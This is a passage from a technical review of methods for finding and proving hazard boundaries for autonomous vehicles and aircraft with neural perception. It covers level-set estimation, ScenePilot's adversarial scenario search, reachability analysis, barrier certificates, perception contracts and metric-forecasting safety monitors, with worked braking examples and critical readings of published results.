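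*Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes the same difficulty for inputs that can take any value in a range, and includes a tolerance ε in its analysis. Sampling only where σ is largest has the opposite weakness, because it uses runs on regions that are clearly safe or unsafe.

Bryan and colleagues measured how many runs each rule needed to classify 99% of test points correctly on artificial functions with two inputs, and 95% on those with four.

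| Rule for choosing the next run | Two inputs, smooth | Two inputs, with jumps | Four inputs, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Verdict least certain | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Largest σ | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

Straddle needed between an eighth and a fifth as many runs as random testing. But going from two inputs to four took twelve times as many runs, even with a lower accuracy target. Straddle needed 1,265 runs for four inputs, almost as many as Sharifi and colleagues budgeted for one search over 29 numbers.

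The function with jumps is also relevant to driving, because the smallest gap changes abruptly when the car goes first at a junction instead of waiting. A Gaussian process designed for smooth functions needs many more runs around such a jump.

### Guarantees and the number of dimensions

Gotovos and colleagues prove that their algorithm eventually classifies every case correctly, except possibly those within a chosen tolerance ε of the threshold, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the unknown function really is a draw from the chosen Gaussian process. It also requires wider intervals, with 1.96 replaced by

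√(2 × ln(N × π² × t² / (6δ))),

where N is the number of candidate cases and t is the number of the step. For the 21 speeds in the example, the multiplier at the third step is 4.2 for a δ of 5%. The guarantee therefore more than doubles the width of the intervals, and the algorithm needs more runs to narrow them.

For one common covariance function and d inputs, the number of steps T that suffices depends on the condition

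T / (ln T)^(d+2) ≥ C / ε²,

where C is a constant that depends on the problem. With T = 1,300, the left side is about 3.5 for one input. For 29 inputs it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, so the theorem promises nothing useful at that budget. The algorithm may do better than the theorem guarantees, but nobody should cite the proof as support for a search over 29 numbers.

The distances between cases point to the same problem. By the earlier estimate, a typical case among 1,300 random ones has almost no neighbours within a distance of 0.1. If results are related only over short distances, σ stays large almost everywhere, so most of the space remains undecided. Bryan and colleagues mapped a boundary in seven dimensions in a cosmological problem, but they started with several hundred thousand random runs and added several hundred thousand more.

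Choosing each run also takes time. The time needed to compute an exact prediction grows with the cube of the number of runs it is based on, so Bryan and colleagues used only the nearest runs for each prediction. Choosing among 2,000 random candidates took them about 20 seconds, while the simulation itself took about three minutes. That overhead would be acceptable for a five-minute driving simulation.

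A tester also needs to know when to stop. The evolutionary searches stop when their budget runs out, regardless of what they have found. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) adds a stopping criterion to a method that samples the candidates hardest to classify. In a boundary search, such a criterion could prevent unnecessary runs, and if the search did not meet it, the developers would know that their map was incomplete.

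### Noisy results move the estimated boundary

Gaussian processes can handle noisy results, but the standard method finds where the average violation crosses the threshold. For safety, the developers want to know where the probability of a violation crosses a limit such as 10%.

In the braking example, with a speed of 15 m/s and a deceleration that varies between 5 and 7 m/s², the standard boundary is a delay of 1.30 seconds, where the average violation is zero. At that delay, 47% of the runs violate the requirement. The limit for a 10% probability of violation is 1.12 seconds, so a developer who used the standard boundary would allow 0.18 seconds too much.

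One remedy is to model the size of the noise as well. The overshoot in the example varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.8 m. In a bell curve, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so the developer can require the average car to have 2.4 m to spare. This gives a limit of 1.15 seconds, close to the correct 1.12.

The size of the noise changes from case to case. Variation in the brakes changes the stopping distance by up to 2.9 m at 10 m/s and up to 11.4 m at 20 m/s. A model with a single noise level would overestimate the noise at low speeds and underestimate it at high ones. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that allows both the noise and the resources a run needs to vary between cases. This could help a tester who has a simple and a detailed simulator. *Evaluating Gaussian Process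 Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018) compares several models and selection rules for noisy simulators, but its artificial test problems have only one to six inputs.

### ScenePilot and the boundary of a driving policy

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2026) searches for situations in which a crash is physically avoidable but the car under test crashes anyway, which it calls the boundary band. A vehicle that cuts in one metre ahead of a fast car may cause a crash that no driver could prevent, and such a crash reveals little about the software. ScenePilot therefore trains an adversary, a program that controls the surrounding road users, to endanger the car without making a crash unavoidable.

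In the braking example with a detector that is one second late, the band runs from 16.3 m/s, the car's own limit, to 21.5 m/s, the physical limit. A faster detector would raise only the lower edge.

ScenePilot calculates two numbers at every time step. The first, a feasibility score, compares the gap between the car and the other vehicle with the distance needed if both brake immediately and as hard as possible. It also counts distance the car could gain by swerving, and a negative score means a crash is unavoidable. The second is an estimate of the risk that the car will crash, made by a small neural network trained during the simulations.

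The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a high reward. It maximizes the risk as long as the feasibility score stays above a limit. Whenever the score is below the limit, or falls below it at the next step, the training update aims to restore feasibility instead. Ruan and colleagues repeatedly move the limit from 0 to 0.35 so that the adversary explores the whole band. During training, 38% of runs with limits between 0 and 0.1 ended in a collision, compared with 7% of runs with limits between 0.3 and 0.35.

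The adversary trained on eight types of traffic situation in the CARLA simulator, with ten routes each and 3,000 runs per route. The ten most dangerous runs from each route were then replayed with three driving policies. On average, 89.3% of the replays ended in a collision, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the strongest of seven earlier methods. These rates come from selected runs, so they do not measure how often a car would crash in such traffic.

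The three policies are also very simple. Each receives four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the forward speed, the turning speed, and whether a vehicle is in front. Ruan and colleagues also tested other driving systems on left turns across oncoming traffic. In the ScenePilot replays, Transfuser collided in 16% of the runs and CARLA's own autopilot in 11%, both far below 89%. The older method KING caused collisions in 4% and 9%, respectively.

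Ruan and colleagues retrained one of the simple policies on the dangerous runs and tested it on two held-out routes per situation. Its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after training on ChatScene's runs. The advantage came mainly from lane changes and left turns, but ChatScene's runs gave better results for both types of obstacle in the road. For each method, they report the best of several saved versions of the policy, which may make the figures look better than a single training run would.

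The upper edge of the band depends on the assumed braking limit, which the feasibility score sets at 3 m/s². If the car can actually brake at 6 m/s², this assumption would lower the calculated physical limit in the braking example from 21.5 to 15.2 m/s. All crashes in the band from 16.3 to 21.5 m/s would then count as unavoidable, and the adversary would learn to avoid causing them. The formula also leaves out road edges and other traffic, so it may count some crashes as avoidable when the only way to avoid them is to swerve into a wall.

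ScenePilot's boundary concerns the driving policy as a whole. The three simple policies have no object detector whose errors could be studied, because their information about whether a vehicle is ahead comes from the simulator. To study a component, one could train an adversary to alter a detector's outputs instead of the traffic, and require that the car would have been safe with correct outputs. Ruan and colleagues did not try this.

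### Comparing the methods

The table includes MLCSHE, the co-evolutionary search from the previous section.

| Method | Does component behaviour vary? | Treatment of noisy verdicts | Size of the problems tried | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus | No, one trained network | None, so chance can create a pair | Roads with 10 control points | Pairs of inputs |
| Level-set estimation | Only if the tester makes it an input | Averages over noise unless adapted | Mostly 1 to 7 numbers | Model with a prediction for every case |
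| ScenePilot | No, one driving policy during training | Learns an average risk, with no threshold probability | Other road users' actions at every step | Trained adversary and a set of dangerous runs |
| MLCSHE | Yes | Compares the unsafe share with a threshold | 29 numbers | List of cases |

None of these methods combines a varying component, a threshold probability and a usable model in a space as large as 29 numbers. Level-set estimation could come closest if engineers described the detector's errors with fewer numbers. They could use delay, distance error and duration for the errors, and add speed, road grip and traffic density. That makes six inputs, which is within the range of the artificial tests. The tester could start by converting MLCSHE's stored cases to these six inputs, then use the straddle rule to choose further runs where the model is uncertain.

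The drawback is that the boundary would depend only on the six numbers. For example, a case where the detector mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle could have the same six inputs as a case with the correct label, but the opposite verdict. The model would treat the difference as noise.

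## Bounding the unsafe region by proof

A mathematical proof can show that every case in a region is safe, including cases nobody has simulated, whereas a statistical model fitted to simulation results can wrongly predict that a case is safe. To construct a proof, engineers describe the system with equations instead of a simulator. The proof holds only under the assumptions they state in advance about how weak the brakes or how wrong the perception may be.

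In the braking example, suppose the deceleration can be anywhere between 5 and 7 m/s² and the delay is one second. A short calculation can rule out a violation in the next run, which no number of successful test runs can do. At 15 m/s, the car covers 15 m during the delay and at most 22.5 m while braking. The total is at most 37.5 m, which is less than the 38.5 m available, so the car meets the requirement in every possible run.

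### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes every state a system can enter from a given set of starting states. If none of those states violates the safety requirement, the system is safe. The analysis can also run backwards from the violations to find every state from which a violation cannot be ruled out. Engineers call this set the backward reachable tube, and its edge is a hazard boundary for the worst case.

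In the braking example, the state consists of the car's speed and its gap to the obstacle. At 15 m/s and with the weakest braking, the car needs 22.5 m to stop and must keep 1.5 m clear. At that speed, the tube therefore contains every gap below 24 m. A car that starts 40 m away enters the tube after travelling 16 m, which takes 1.07 seconds. Any shorter delay is safe, whatever the deceleration is.

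Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, assigns a value V to each state. V is the smallest safety margin that the system will have during the rest of the run if everything uncertain turns out as badly as possible. States with a value of zero or less form the tube. The computation starts at the end of the run, where V equals the current margin l, and works backwards in time by solving

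min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0.

H is the lowest rate at which the system's motion can change V. The second term ensures that V never exceeds the current margin.

The standard version assumes that the controller knows the true state, which a car with a fallible detector does not. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) therefore fixes the controller and searches for the most harmful perception errors. The controller receives the true state plus an error, which can take any value within chosen bounds at every moment. If the controller is simple, the method finds the most harmful error exactly, and if the result is unsafe, it also gives the sequence of errors that causes it. If the controller is a neural network, the method calculates limits on the commands it might give and assumes that any command between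 those limits can occur. The paper applies the method to a taxiing aircraft and a rover.

The method usually solves the equation on a grid of states, so it can handle only a few variables before the grid becomes too large.

### Over-approximation and its cost

Most reachability methods save computing time by replacing the exact set of reachable states with an over-approximation, which is a larger set with a simpler shape, such as a box. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is certainly safe. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them.

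Suppose a detector always reports an obstacle when the car is two seconds away from it, and the car's speed is between 10 and 15 m/s. The gap is then 20 m at the lowest speed and 30 m at the highest. Even with the weakest braking, the car always stops in time. But a box stores the ranges of speed and gap separately, so it also includes a car at 15 m/s with a gap of only 20 m. That car would need 24 m to stop, so the proof fails, even though this case cannot occur.

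Splitting the speed range at 12.5 m/s solves the problem. The worst case in the slower box is 12.5 m/s with a gap of 20 m, where the car needs 17.1 m. In the faster box, it is 15 m/s with a gap of 25 m, where the car needs 24 m. Two boxes are enough here, but splitting the range of each of the 29 numbers used by Sharifi and colleagues once would produce about 540 million boxes.

### Barrier certificates

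A barrier certificate proves safety without computing the reachable states. It is a function B that is positive on all unsafe states and can never become positive during a run that starts from a permitted state. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, give three conditions for a system that moves in steps:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
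2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
3. B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ) × B(s) for every state s and the state s′ that follows it, where λ is a constant above 0 and at most 1.

The third condition ensures that if B is zero or negative at one step, it stays that way at the next. A run that begins at a permitted starting state therefore cannot cross the level set B = 0 and reach the unsafe states beyond it.

For the braking car, let r be the part of the delay that still remains. A suitable function is

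B = v × r + v²/10 + 1.5 − gap.

During the delay, v × r and the gap shrink by the same amount, so B stays constant. It also stays constant if the car then brakes at 5 m/s², and falls if the car brakes harder. Condition 3 also requires positive values of B to shrink, which they do not at exactly 5 m/s², but this doesn't matter for a car that starts with B at or below zero, because its B never becomes positive. At the start of the 15 m/s run, B equals 15 × delay − 16, which is zero at a delay of 1.07 seconds, the same limit that reachability analysis gave.

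A suitable B is much harder to guess for a complicated system, so Zhi and colleagues train a neural network to serve as B. They first fit the network to a sample of states. A verification program then checks the conditions for all states and adds any counterexamples to the training data. The cycle repeats until a function passes or time runs out. If no function passes, the system may still be safe.

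The method was tested on four standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with random noise added to the observed state. None of the certified systems failed in simulation, but each problem has at most four state variables.

### Bounding the probability of a violation

If random noise can always cause a violation, no certificate of absolute safety exists, but a similar function B can bound the probability of a violation. B must be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 on the unsafe states. Outside the unsafe states, the average value of B after the next step must not exceed its current value. The probability that a run starting in state s₀ ever becomes unsafe is then at most B(s₀).

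Suppose B starts at 0.02 and each run stops at its first violation. The average of B over all runs then never rises above 0.02. B is at least 1 in every unsafe run, so if more than 2% of runs became unsafe, the average would exceed 0.02.

In a long enough run, even rare noise may eventually cause a violation, and the bound then becomes useless. Zhi and colleagues therefore also give a version for a limited number of steps T, in which the average of B may rise by up to c per step:

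probability of a violation within T steps ≤ B(s₀) + c × T.

With B(s₀) = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and 200 steps, the bound is 3%.

If the deceleration is random, the probability of a violation is the smallest function that satisfies the conditions for B, so it gives the tightest bound. In the braking example, this probability reaches 10% at a delay of 1.12 seconds. The bound applies to a single case, not to the share of unsafe cases around it. A training program will usually find a function larger than the true probability, which makes the limit on the delay stricter than necessary.

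### The price of a guarantee

Guaranteeing the requirement even at the worst deceleration of 5 m/s² means limiting the delay to about 1.07 seconds, though at 1.12 seconds only one run in ten violates it. Lowering the limit by 0.05 seconds to remove that risk seems worthwhile. The reduction is small because the weakest braking in the example is not much weaker than the average of 6 m/s².

The drawback grows quickly if braking can be weaker. The last column of the table uses a bell curve for deceleration, with the same average and spread as in the original example.

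| Weakest braking covered | Longest guaranteed delay at 15 m/s | Chance of weaker braking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 1.07 s | 4% |
| 4 m/s² | 0.69 s | 0.03% |
| 3 m/s² | 0.07 s | 1 in 10 million |

A bell curve has no lowest value, so no delay is certain to be safe. The developers have to decide which conditions are too unlikely to cover, and the guarantee then depends on the probabilities it was meant to avoid.

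An error in the equations can also invalidate the guarantee. With the 0.2-second brake lag from the comparison of simulators, the longest safe delay at a deceleration of 5 m/s² is 0.87 seconds, but a proof that left out the lag would still approve a delay of one second.

### Why cameras are the obstacle

To prove that a car with a camera is safe, engineers would need a formula for the image the camera records in each state. The image depends on the car's position, but also on light, road surface, dirt and many other things. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, point out that nobody knows all these factors or exactly how they affect the image. They conclude that trying to prove anything about the step from the world to the image makes no sense.

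The other difficulty is the network that processes the image. Its formula is known exactly, but it can have millions of parameters. Existing tools usually prove only that small changes to one image do not alter the output, and such a proof covers little of what happens over a whole drive.

One can still model a limited set of images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) represents uncertainty about what the camera sees as geometric changes to the image. A verification program can then calculate bounds on the images possible in each state and use them to over-approximate the set of reachable states. Fog and glare are not geometric changes, so they would need a different model.

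The more common solution avoids images by leaving out the camera and the network. Engineers instead work out how wrong the perception output may be before the rest of the system fails. This gives a hazard boundary in terms of component error, which remains valid after the network is retrained.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies the set M(x) of outputs that perception may give in each true state x. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Let R be a set of safe states within which a good controller can keep the car.

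- Conformance: in every state in R and every environment considered, the real output belongs to M(x).
- Correctness: if the car is in R and the controller receives any output in M(x), the car is still in R after the next step.

If both conditions hold, a car that starts in R never leaves it. Engineers can prove the correctness condition because it involves only the controller and the car's motion, but they can only test conformance, which involves the camera and the network.

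Suppose the braking car starts to brake when the detector reports a gap of 30 m. With the weakest braking, it needs a true gap of v²/10 + 1.5 metres. The detector may therefore overstate the distance by at most

28.5 − v²/10 metres.

The detector can safely overstate the distance to an obstacle by up to 18.5 m at 10 m/s and 6 m at 15 m/s. Understating the distance only makes the car brake early. Above 16.9 m/s, the car starts braking too late even with a perfect detector. A test engineer could check on any labelled image of an obstacle whether the detector's error is within the limit for a given speed.

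Hsieh and colleagues construct such sets for a lane-keeping car whose network estimates its direction and its distance from the lane centre. They use recorded outputs to fit a simple formula for the typical estimate in each part of the state space. They centre each set on this estimate and make it as large as the safety requirement allows. A program-analysis tool checks the result against the controller's code. The contract is therefore safe by construction, but the real network's outputs may fall outside it. In favourable conditions, over 90% of them fell within it. In some parts of the state space the match was poor, partly because the requirement had to hold at every step.

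A contract of this kind can rule out a harmless error. If the detector overstates the distance in one frame but is correct in the next, the car may react only a fraction of a second late, yet the first output can still violate the contract.

Contracts can also cover larger systems and identify dangerous conditions. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed an aircraft landing (six state dimensions) and a drone flying through gates (twelve). Their method narrows the range of states and environments until it can establish a contract. It identified a low sun as one possibly unsafe condition.

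### The weakest assumption on perception

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute the weakest assumption on perception for a simplified model. This assumption permits every sequence of outputs that keeps the system safe and forbids all others, so a perception component makes the system safe if and only if it satisfies the assumption. Like the hazard boundary of Sharifi and colleagues, this one applies to any component, but it is exact within the model.

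Their example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The simplest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings. The computation works as follows:

1. The program combines the models of the controller and the aircraft, and allows perception to output anything.
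2. It marks every state that violates one of the two requirements as an error.
3. It works backwards and also marks states from which an error can follow without any further mistake by perception.
4. It merges histories that look identical from the perception outputs, and marks the merged state as an error if any of them could lead to one.
5. It removes the marked states. The output sequences that remain possible make up the assumption.

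The result shows that many wrong estimates are harmless. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading further right, so it must turn left. The controller turns left after the correct estimate and after two wrong ones, "right of the line and straight" and "on the line and heading right". The other six of the nine possible estimates lead to a violation.

This computation handles moderately large models. For a model with 101 positions and three headings, a laptop took 82 seconds to compute the assumption, which had 301 states. Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove that TaxiNet satisfies it, for the same reasons that cameras make proof difficult in general. For both versions of the network they considered, the probability of breaking the assumption approached 100% as the run became longer. This version of the assumption refers only to the network's estimates, because a real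 aircraft does not know its true position. That makes it stricter than one that also uses the true position, so breaking it does not necessarily lead to an accident.

### Putting a number on imperfect perception

A contract doesn't give the probability of an accident once perception has violated it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) calculates one by replacing the camera and network with a table of error rates. The table records how often TaxiNet gave each estimate for each true state of the taxiing aircraft on a set of test images. Combined with models of the controller and the aircraft, these rates give the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line.

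They treated bright and dark images separately. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. Assuming the aircraft starts centred and straight at least nine times out of ten, the worst-case probability of an error over 40 steps was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. A single table for all the images would have given 31%, overstating the risk in bright light and understating it in the dark.

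The calculation works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. But the result applies to one trained network, and the error rates are only as representative as the images. The model also draws each estimate independently, so it may underestimate the danger of a mistake that lasts several seconds.

### Correcting perception during a drive

A contract is hard to use during a drive because it starts from the true state, which the car does not know. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse it. For an output y, they look for

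M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)},

the set of all true states in which perception could have given that output. If the detector reports a gap of 20 m in fog, the set might contain gaps from 14 to 23 m. The car then acts as if the most dangerous of these were true. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) uses a related idea, in which a learned model estimates the possible error from the perceived value.

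The reversed contract came directly from data. For three hours, a safe controller drove a car in the CARLA simulator on three types of road in 20 kinds of weather, producing about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs. A Bayesian neural network was trained on 80% of the pairs. Because its parameters are random, repeated queries with the same perception output give different possible states, which together form the set. The most dangerous state in the set is the one with the highest risk score, which rises as the car approaches another vehicle or the edge of its lane. The controller receives the output that perfect perception would give in that state.

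Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the true state always lies in the set and the risk score ranks states correctly. For the ranking to be correct, any command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one.

They tested the correction on a car that keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With real perception, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the 45 scenarios with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these safe (73%), and the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish them than with perfect perception. They deliberately chose extreme weather, so these figures do not describe ordinary driving.

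In the logs of the 12 remaining failures, the true state was sometimes outside the set, which breaks the condition of the proof. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, the chance of 50 correct sets in a row would be about 1%. The condition was probably also broken in many of the 33 successful drives, so their safety is an experimental result rather than a consequence of the proof.

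The number of failures also varied with the controller. Nine of the 12 occurred with the first controller, three with the second and none with the third, although all three used the same perception software. The third controller may have tolerated perception errors better, or it may have kept the car in positions where fewer errors occurred. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because repeating the same test in CARLA can produce different verdicts, and Miao and colleagues report only one verdict per scenario.

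### Limits in 2025 and 2026

Proofs that include the neural network itself still work only for very small networks. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on the probability that a network's output is safe when its inputs contain random noise. Their program divides the input space into boxes and tries to prove that each one is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and makes small boxes only near it. The total probability of the boxes it cannot classify measures how much remains unknown.

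On nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability remained undecided. A method that only halves boxes had not finished after two hours. On rocket-landing networks with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons, between 8% and 65% remained undecided. With that much undecided, the result would hardly help a developer judge whether the rocket is safe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the computation can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a camera image has more than a million inputs.

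The new method works with networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and with other common types of network. ProbStar, the competing tool in these tests, accepts only ReLU networks.

Proofs about a complete control loop can use larger networks if they assume a limit on the perception error. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a path and a controller together, and guarantees safety as long as the assumed limit holds. In a test with a small racing car, every run was safe, compared with 93% of runs using an earlier method. The car's state had only three variables (two for position and one for heading), and its lidar supplied 64 readings at a time. The aircraft model used by Lin and colleagues also has three variables. Watson and colleagues place no limit on the size of the network, but their models have a finite number of states.

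A proof for Pylot, the driving system that Sharifi and colleagues searched, would need equations for its planning software and for every other road user, as well as limits on the detector's errors over an entire drive. A proof is more realistic for a small function such as emergency braking, where speed, gap and delay describe most of what matters.

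## Using the boundary in a safety monitor

A safety monitor has to detect that a running system is approaching the hazard boundary, early enough for a fallback to work. In his thesis, Sharifi distinguishes two kinds of fallback. The system can hand control to a simpler component that is less efficient but more trustworthy, or it can carry out a prepared manoeuvre such as an emergency stop.

### What happens at each time step

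A monitor repeats the same steps throughout the drive:

1. It reads the component's recent outputs and whatever information it has about the situation, such as speed and weather.
2. It estimates how close the system will come to violating its safety requirement in the next few seconds if the component stays in control.
3. It compares the estimate with a limit that the developers have chosen.
4. It either lets the component's output through or blocks it and starts the fallback.

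The braking example shows how far ahead the monitor has to look. Suppose the detector misses the stopped obstacle completely, and the fallback is to brake at a deceleration of a. Braking from speed v takes v²/(2a) metres. Without braking, the car covers that distance in

v / (2a)

seconds, so the fallback has to start at least that long before the car would come within 1.5 m of the obstacle.

| Speed | Warning needed at 6 m/s² | Warning needed at 3 m/s² |
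|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.8 s | 1.7 s |
| 15 m/s | 1.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 20 m/s | 1.7 s | 3.3 s |
| 25 m/s | 2.1 s | 4.2 s |

A monitor that looks three seconds ahead is adequate on a dry road at all these speeds. On a slippery road, it warns too late above 18 m/s. If it makes only one forecast per second, the warning can shrink to two seconds, which lowers that limit to 12 m/s.

### Why a list of boundary cases is not yet a monitor

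MLCSHE, the boundary search described earlier, produces a list of about 167 cases near the boundary. The simplest monitor based on this list would raise an alarm whenever the current drive resembles a listed case. A listed case can lie on either side of the boundary, so the monitor would also need the verdicts of the surrounding runs, which MLCSHE stores.

A drive will rarely be a close match for any of the 1,300 stored runs, because they leave most of a 29-dimensional space empty. A monitor therefore needs a model that predicts what happens between the stored runs, and the developers have to test that model on runs it was not fitted to.

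A stored case also describes a complete run, while the monitor has only the part that has already happened. Eleven numbers describe each detected object, but the monitor can fill in only six while the object is still in view. The other five, the time of disappearance and the edges of the last box, are not yet known. The same beginning can lead to a safe or an unsafe run, so the monitor has to forecast the rest.

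The hardest problem is that the monitor does not have access to the true state of the world. While the detector in the braking example is missing the obstacle, its output gives no sign of one, so a monitor that calculated the gap to the next vehicle from that output would treat the road as empty and raise no alarm. Only another source of information, such as radar, can show that the delay has begun.

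### Forecasting the safety metric

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a monitor that predicts the violation measure, called the safety metric in the paper, over the next few seconds. A value of zero or more is a violation. Its inputs are the metric's recent values, the component's recent outputs and a description of the scenario. The monitor does not need access to the component's parameters or training data, which companies often lack when they buy a component from a supplier.

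The forecast is a range of possible values instead of a single number. The developers choose a quantile q, and the monitor raises an alarm if the forecast for that quantile reaches zero at any step up to the forecast horizon h:

alarm if max(ŷ_q(t+1), …, ŷ_q(t+h)) ≥ 0.

Setting a monitor to a higher quantile of the forecast makes it more cautious. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 5 m of the centre line and is now 3 m away, so the metric is −2 m. The median forecast might peak at −1 m and the 95% quantile at 0.3 m. A monitor set to the 95% quantile would raise an alarm, but one set to the median would not.

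One set of experiments used an aircraft taxiing in the flight simulator X-Plane. TinyTaxiNet, a smaller open-source version of the TaxiNet network described earlier, estimated the aircraft's position and heading. The aircraft had to stay within 5 m of the centre line and keep its heading within 5 degrees of the line's direction. The researchers ran 1,996 scenarios averaging 200 seconds each, varying the time of day, the cloud cover and the aircraft's starting position and heading.

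The other experiments used a lane-keeping network in the Udacity driving simulator, with recordings from an earlier study. The car drove 31 laps in clear weather, fog, rain and snow, and the researchers cut the recordings into 175 episodes. This dataset is less than 1% the size of the aircraft dataset.

None of these simulations came from MLCSHE. Sharifi and his co-authors leave to future work whether a boundary search could reduce the data needed to train a monitor. The thesis likewise treats finding the boundary and monitoring the system as separate objectives. The forecasting results therefore give no direct evidence that a boundary found by MLCSHE improves a monitor.

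Data from a boundary search might improve the forecasts, which were less accurate where the data contained few violations, because the search produces many runs that are close to a violation. But such data would make violations look far more common than they are on the road, which could cause false alarms. The forecaster also learns from drives with one particular network. Its predictions depend on what that network will output next, so it may need retraining when the network changes, even though a boundary over any component would remain valid.

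### The four models and the two horizons

The researchers compared four neural networks for forecasting. Three are sequence-to-sequence models, which predict all future steps at once: a plain version called Seq2Seq, a convolutional network called MQCNN, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT). The fourth, DeepAR, predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction to make the next, so its errors can build up. DeepAR also does not take the component's outputs as input.

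With a horizon of three seconds, TFT gave the best overall results in both systems. The measure of overall accuracy was the F3-score, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall. In terms of counts,

F3 = 10 × hits / (10 × hits + 9 × misses + false alarms),

so one missed violation costs as much as nine false alarms. For the distance from the centre line, where violations were common in the data, the F3-score exceeded 95% for every model and setting except Seq2Seq at 12 seconds. At the most cautious quantile, TFT scored 99% for distance, 77% for the aircraft's heading and 93% for lane keeping.

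Forecasts with a 12-second horizon were less accurate overall. DeepAR was the best model at that horizon, although it never received the component's outputs. The experiments don't show how much those outputs contribute to the forecast, because every other model received them.

Sharifi and colleagues chose a three-second forecast because a person needs about that long to take over a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour. But a person who takes over three seconds after the alarm has no time left to brake or steer before the violation. The forecast is therefore more useful for triggering an automatic fallback than for alerting a person.

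Computing time is a smaller problem. At either horizon, the three sequence-to-sequence models took about 2 milliseconds per forecast, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 cm. DeepAR took 10 milliseconds or more in some of the 12-second settings. For comparison, the rules of a race for autonomous cars limit each planning and control cycle to 10 milliseconds. The forecast times come from a data-centre graphics processor, and a vehicle's onboard computer may be slower.

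### How much of the high score is early warning

For the distance requirement, many of the violations the monitor "predicted" had probably already begun, so a score above 95% does not show that it almost always warns of a violation in advance.

The reported counts imply that about 49,000 forecast windows contained a distance violation. The researchers trained on the first four-fifths of each run and tested on the last fifth, which lasts about 40 seconds on average. About 1,040 runs (52%) had violations in the test part, which makes an average of 47 windows with a violation in each of those runs. Because one window starts every second, this is possible only if these runs were longer than average and the aircraft was outside the limit for almost all of the test period.

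The aircraft's behaviour fits this explanation, because in many runs it followed an imaginary line parallel to the centre line and more than 5 m from it. A simple rule that predicts a violation in three seconds whenever the aircraft is already outside the limit would then catch most violations. The study does not compare its models with this rule. It also does not report separately how often they predicted a violation while the aircraft was still within the limit, which is the figure that matters most for a fallback.

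The heading results are a better test of early warning because the violations were brief. About 2,270 windows contained a violation, roughly five per affected run, and a one-second violation appears in three successive windows.

The training and test data came from the same runs, so the results don't show how the monitor would perform in a scenario it had never encountered. Within the tested scenarios, its accuracy varied with the conditions. For distance, TFT's F3-score was lowest, at 95%, on afternoons with moderate or heavy cloud. The researchers suggest collecting more training data under such conditions and watching the system more closely when they occur.

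### Missed hazards against false alarms

With a more cautious quantile, the monitor misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. The table shows TFT's average counts for the taxiing aircraft at the three-second horizon.

| Quantile | Distance: missed | Distance: false alarms | Heading: missed | Heading: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 729 | 348 | 867 | 345 |
| 0.95 | 131 | 1,677 | 420 | 1,753 |
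| 0.975 | 78 | 2,190 | 326 | 2,386 |
| 0.995 | 17 | 4,026 | 154 | 4,809 |

The monitor missed 38% of the heading violations when it used the median forecast. With the highest quantile, it missed 7%, but more than two-thirds of its alarms were false.

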